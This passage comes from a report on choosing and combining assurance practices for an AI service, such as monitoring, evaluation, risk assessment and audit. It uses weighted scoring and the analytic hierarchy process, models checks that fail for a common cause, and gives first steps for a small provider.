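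The evidence on whether certified firms suffer fewer breaches is thinner. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that sets out basic security steps, and firms need the certificate to win certain public contracts. In one study of four invented companies, 137 of 200 known software flaws chosen at random could have affected them, and the scheme's controls would have fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those 137. Woods and Seymour expect the real benefit to be well below that. The study assumed that firms install updates promptly, which many don't, and attackers only ever use about 5% of flaws, choosing those that suit them rather than picking at random.

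A fairer test would follow real firms, comparing those that had to get the certificate for a public contract with similar firms that didn't bid. A legal requirement is less likely than a voluntary choice to select the more careful firms. For a certificate in AI management such as ISO/IEC 42001, the test would also have to count harms other than break-ins, such as telling a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, which could happen even at a firm with excellent security.

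### Ranking by weighted criteria

A provider that has to choose anyway can at least show its reasoning. The simplest formal method is additive weighting, in which staff score each option on several criteria, multiply each score by the criterion's weight, and add up the results.

The scores below are invented and run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The first set of weights might suit a manager who has to keep the service running, and the second might suit a customer deciding whether to trust it.

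| | Range of failures | Speed | Independence | Low cost | Evidence | Manager's total | Customer's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager's weights | 20% | 40% | 5% | 25% | 10% | | |
| Customer's weights | 20% | 10% | 50% | 5% | 15% | | |
| Security monitoring | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.20 | 2.10 |
| Staff training | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.40 | 1.45 |
| Continuous evaluation | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3.60 | 2.65 |
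| Risk assessment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.85 |
| Independent audit | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.10 | 3.30 |

The manager ranks the audit last and the customer ranks it first, although both used the same scores. Neither is mistaken, because the manager needs to hear about faults right away, while the customer needs to hear about them from someone other than the provider.

Small changes can also reorder the manager's list. If the provider hires an outside firm to monitor at night, the cost score for monitoring might rise from 1 to 3. Monitoring would then score 3.70 and overtake evaluation.

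People often find it hard to say that speed deserves 40% and not 30%. The analytic hierarchy process asks them an easier question, namely which of two criteria matters more and by how much. Suppose the manager considers only speed, cost and independence, and says that speed is three times as important as cost and five times as important as independence, while cost is twice as important as independence. The weights come from the geometric mean of each criterion's comparisons, counting its comparison with itself as 1:

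- speed: ∛(1 × 3 × 5) = 2.47
- cost: ∛(1/3 × 1 × 2) = 0.87
- independence: ∛(1/5 × 1/2 × 1) = 0.46

Dividing each by their sum gives weights of about 65%, 23% and 12%. The comparisons also show whether the manager is consistent. If speed is three times as important as cost, and cost twice as important as independence, speed should be six times as important as independence. An answer of five is close enough, but an answer of one half would contradict the other two comparisons, and the manager should reconsider them.

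The full method also compares the practices in pairs on each criterion. With five practices and five criteria, people must make 50 comparisons between practices and ten between criteria, which is a lot when they may be guessing.

*An Aggregated Fuzzy Model for the Selection of a Managed Security Service* (Shahrasbi, Shamizanjani and colleagues, 2017) sets out 39 criteria in eight classes for choosing an outside firm to run a company's security. Experts in Iran weighted the criteria, and four decision makers rated eight firms in words from "worst" to "best". The researchers turned each word into a range of numbers, so that "good" meant anything from 5 to 10, with 7.5 the most plausible value. They then ranked the firms by four methods, including one that added up the weighted scores and one that favoured the firm closest to an imaginary ideal and furthest from an imaginary worst case. The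 rankings differed, so the researchers used a fifth calculation to combine them. The model is a careful way to record opinions, but this was a worked example, so it can't show that the winning firm would have stopped more attacks.

Beissel (2016), in *A Critical Perspective on Safeguard Selection Processes*, notes that additive weighting and pairwise comparison can produce different winners when the options are close. He also warns that exact figures can give a false impression of objectivity, because whoever sets the weights can steer the result. The most important weakness here is that adding up scores lets a very good mark hide a very bad one. The audit ranks first on the customer's list despite the lowest possible score for speed, and a customer who relied on audits alone might not learn about a three-hour break-in until the following December.

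### Complements or substitutes?

The usual advice to use all the practices, because they complement one another, is probably right. Brundage and colleagues, for example, write that auditing complements a company's own safety work and doesn't replace it. But the usual calculation behind this advice overstates the benefit of combining the practices.

Suppose three checks each miss 30% of faults. If they miss faults independently of one another, all three will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. But some faults have a feature that makes every check succeed or fail together. If *m* is the share that each check misses, *k* the number of checks and *s* the share of faults with such a common cause, then

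share missed by all = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *m*^*k*

If a fifth of faults are in that group, the three checks together miss about 8% of all faults (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.027). This is three times what the simple calculation gives, although each check is as good as before.

The October dosing fault was of this kind. The evaluation, the risk assessment and any audit that only repeated the provider's test would all have relied on the same 500 questions, so together they would have provided only one independent check for that fault.

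A fourth check with the same blind spot would reduce the missed share only from 8.2% to 6.6%. Cutting the common causes from a fifth of faults to a tenth would reduce it to 5.4% without a new check. A provider with three checks may gain more from making them differ than from adding another. For instance, it could have an outside pharmacist write the auditor's questions, or it could take new test cases from complaints instead of the engineers' list.

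The formula also shows that checks can partly substitute for one another. With a fifth of faults sharing a cause, the first check catches 70% of all faults, the second adds about 17 percentage points and the third only 5. A provider could reasonably decline the third if it costs as much as the first. This reasoning doesn't extend to checks that look for different things. A second test of dosing answers is a partial substitute for the first, but a provider can't detect a stolen key by adding more dosing tests.

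The stronger argument for combining the practices is that most of them need information from the others.

| Practice | Evidence it supplies | Where the provider uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security monitoring | What people ask, how often, and which attacks they try | Risk assessment, and new questions for evaluation |
| Staff training | Reviewers and markers who apply the same standard | Monitoring and evaluation |
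| Continuous evaluation | Error rates for the current version | Risk assessment and audit |
| Risk assessment | Which failures matter, and how many are too many | Alarm thresholds, pass marks and the scope of the audit |
| Independent audit | Whether the records, samples and tests are sound | All of the others |

For example, the invented provider first estimated 2.2 dosing injuries a year by combining a count of questions from monitoring with an error rate from evaluation.

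But errors pass from one practice to the next in the same way. If the software that sorts conversations by topic recognised only half of the dosing questions, staff would multiply 4% by 1,500 instead of 3,000 and arrive at an estimate of 1.1 injuries a year. Neither the evaluation nor the risk assessment would reveal the error, which is a good reason for auditors to check a few inputs at their source as well as the final estimate.

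No one yet has a good measurement of how much the five practices achieve together. A provider could roughly estimate this by planting harmless faults, as a board might to test its auditors, and recording which practices find each one. The faults that all five miss would be more useful than the total number found, because they would show where the practices fail for a common reason.

### What a small provider should do first

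A six-person company that sells restaurants a booking assistant built on another company's model, for example, can't keep someone on watch all night or pay €200,000 for an audit. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* describes a similar problem in local government. CACR, a cybersecurity centre at Indiana University, was designing a security assessment for Indiana's towns and counties and decided that it couldn't simply apply an existing standard in full. It looked for a short set of realistic measures supported by some evidence.

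The insurance data suggest that the booking company should start with prevention. It should delete old accounts and keys, close services it doesn't use, replace unsupported software and install urgent updates within a week. It should also require a second proof of identity on every account, including the founders'. Most of this takes a few days of work, and it leaves less to monitor.

Next, the company should switch on the logs it already has and set a daily spending limit on its supplier's key. The limit is a crude form of monitoring, but it works when nobody is watching and caps the bill if somebody steals the key. An automatic check for a changed model costs about half a dollar a year.

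The company also needs a small test set to run after every change it makes and whenever that check raises an alarm. About 130 cases before a change and 130 after it are enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 92% to 80%. Marking the new answers takes a little over four hours, at two minutes each. The test would probably miss a fall to 90%, which may be acceptable for restaurant bookings.

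A first risk assessment can fit on one page that lists the five worst things the assistant could do, the safeguard against each, and the events that would prompt a review of the assessment. If the assistant takes bookings for people with severe food allergies, one of the five could kill somebody. The company should then do the risk assessment before everything except the basic security work, and it may decide that the assistant should pass every message about allergies to a person.

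Training can be short for a team of six, because they can easily talk to each other. They should first learn who may switch off the assistant and whom to call at the model's supplier, and a general phishing course can come later. An hour's drill will show whether the supplier's phone number works.

An independent audit comes last for most companies of this size, unless a customer or a law requires it sooner. A narrow audit is better value than a broad certificate. For perhaps a few days' fees, an outsider could draw a random sample of the company's changes, look for the test results for each, and write 50 questions that nobody at the company has seen.
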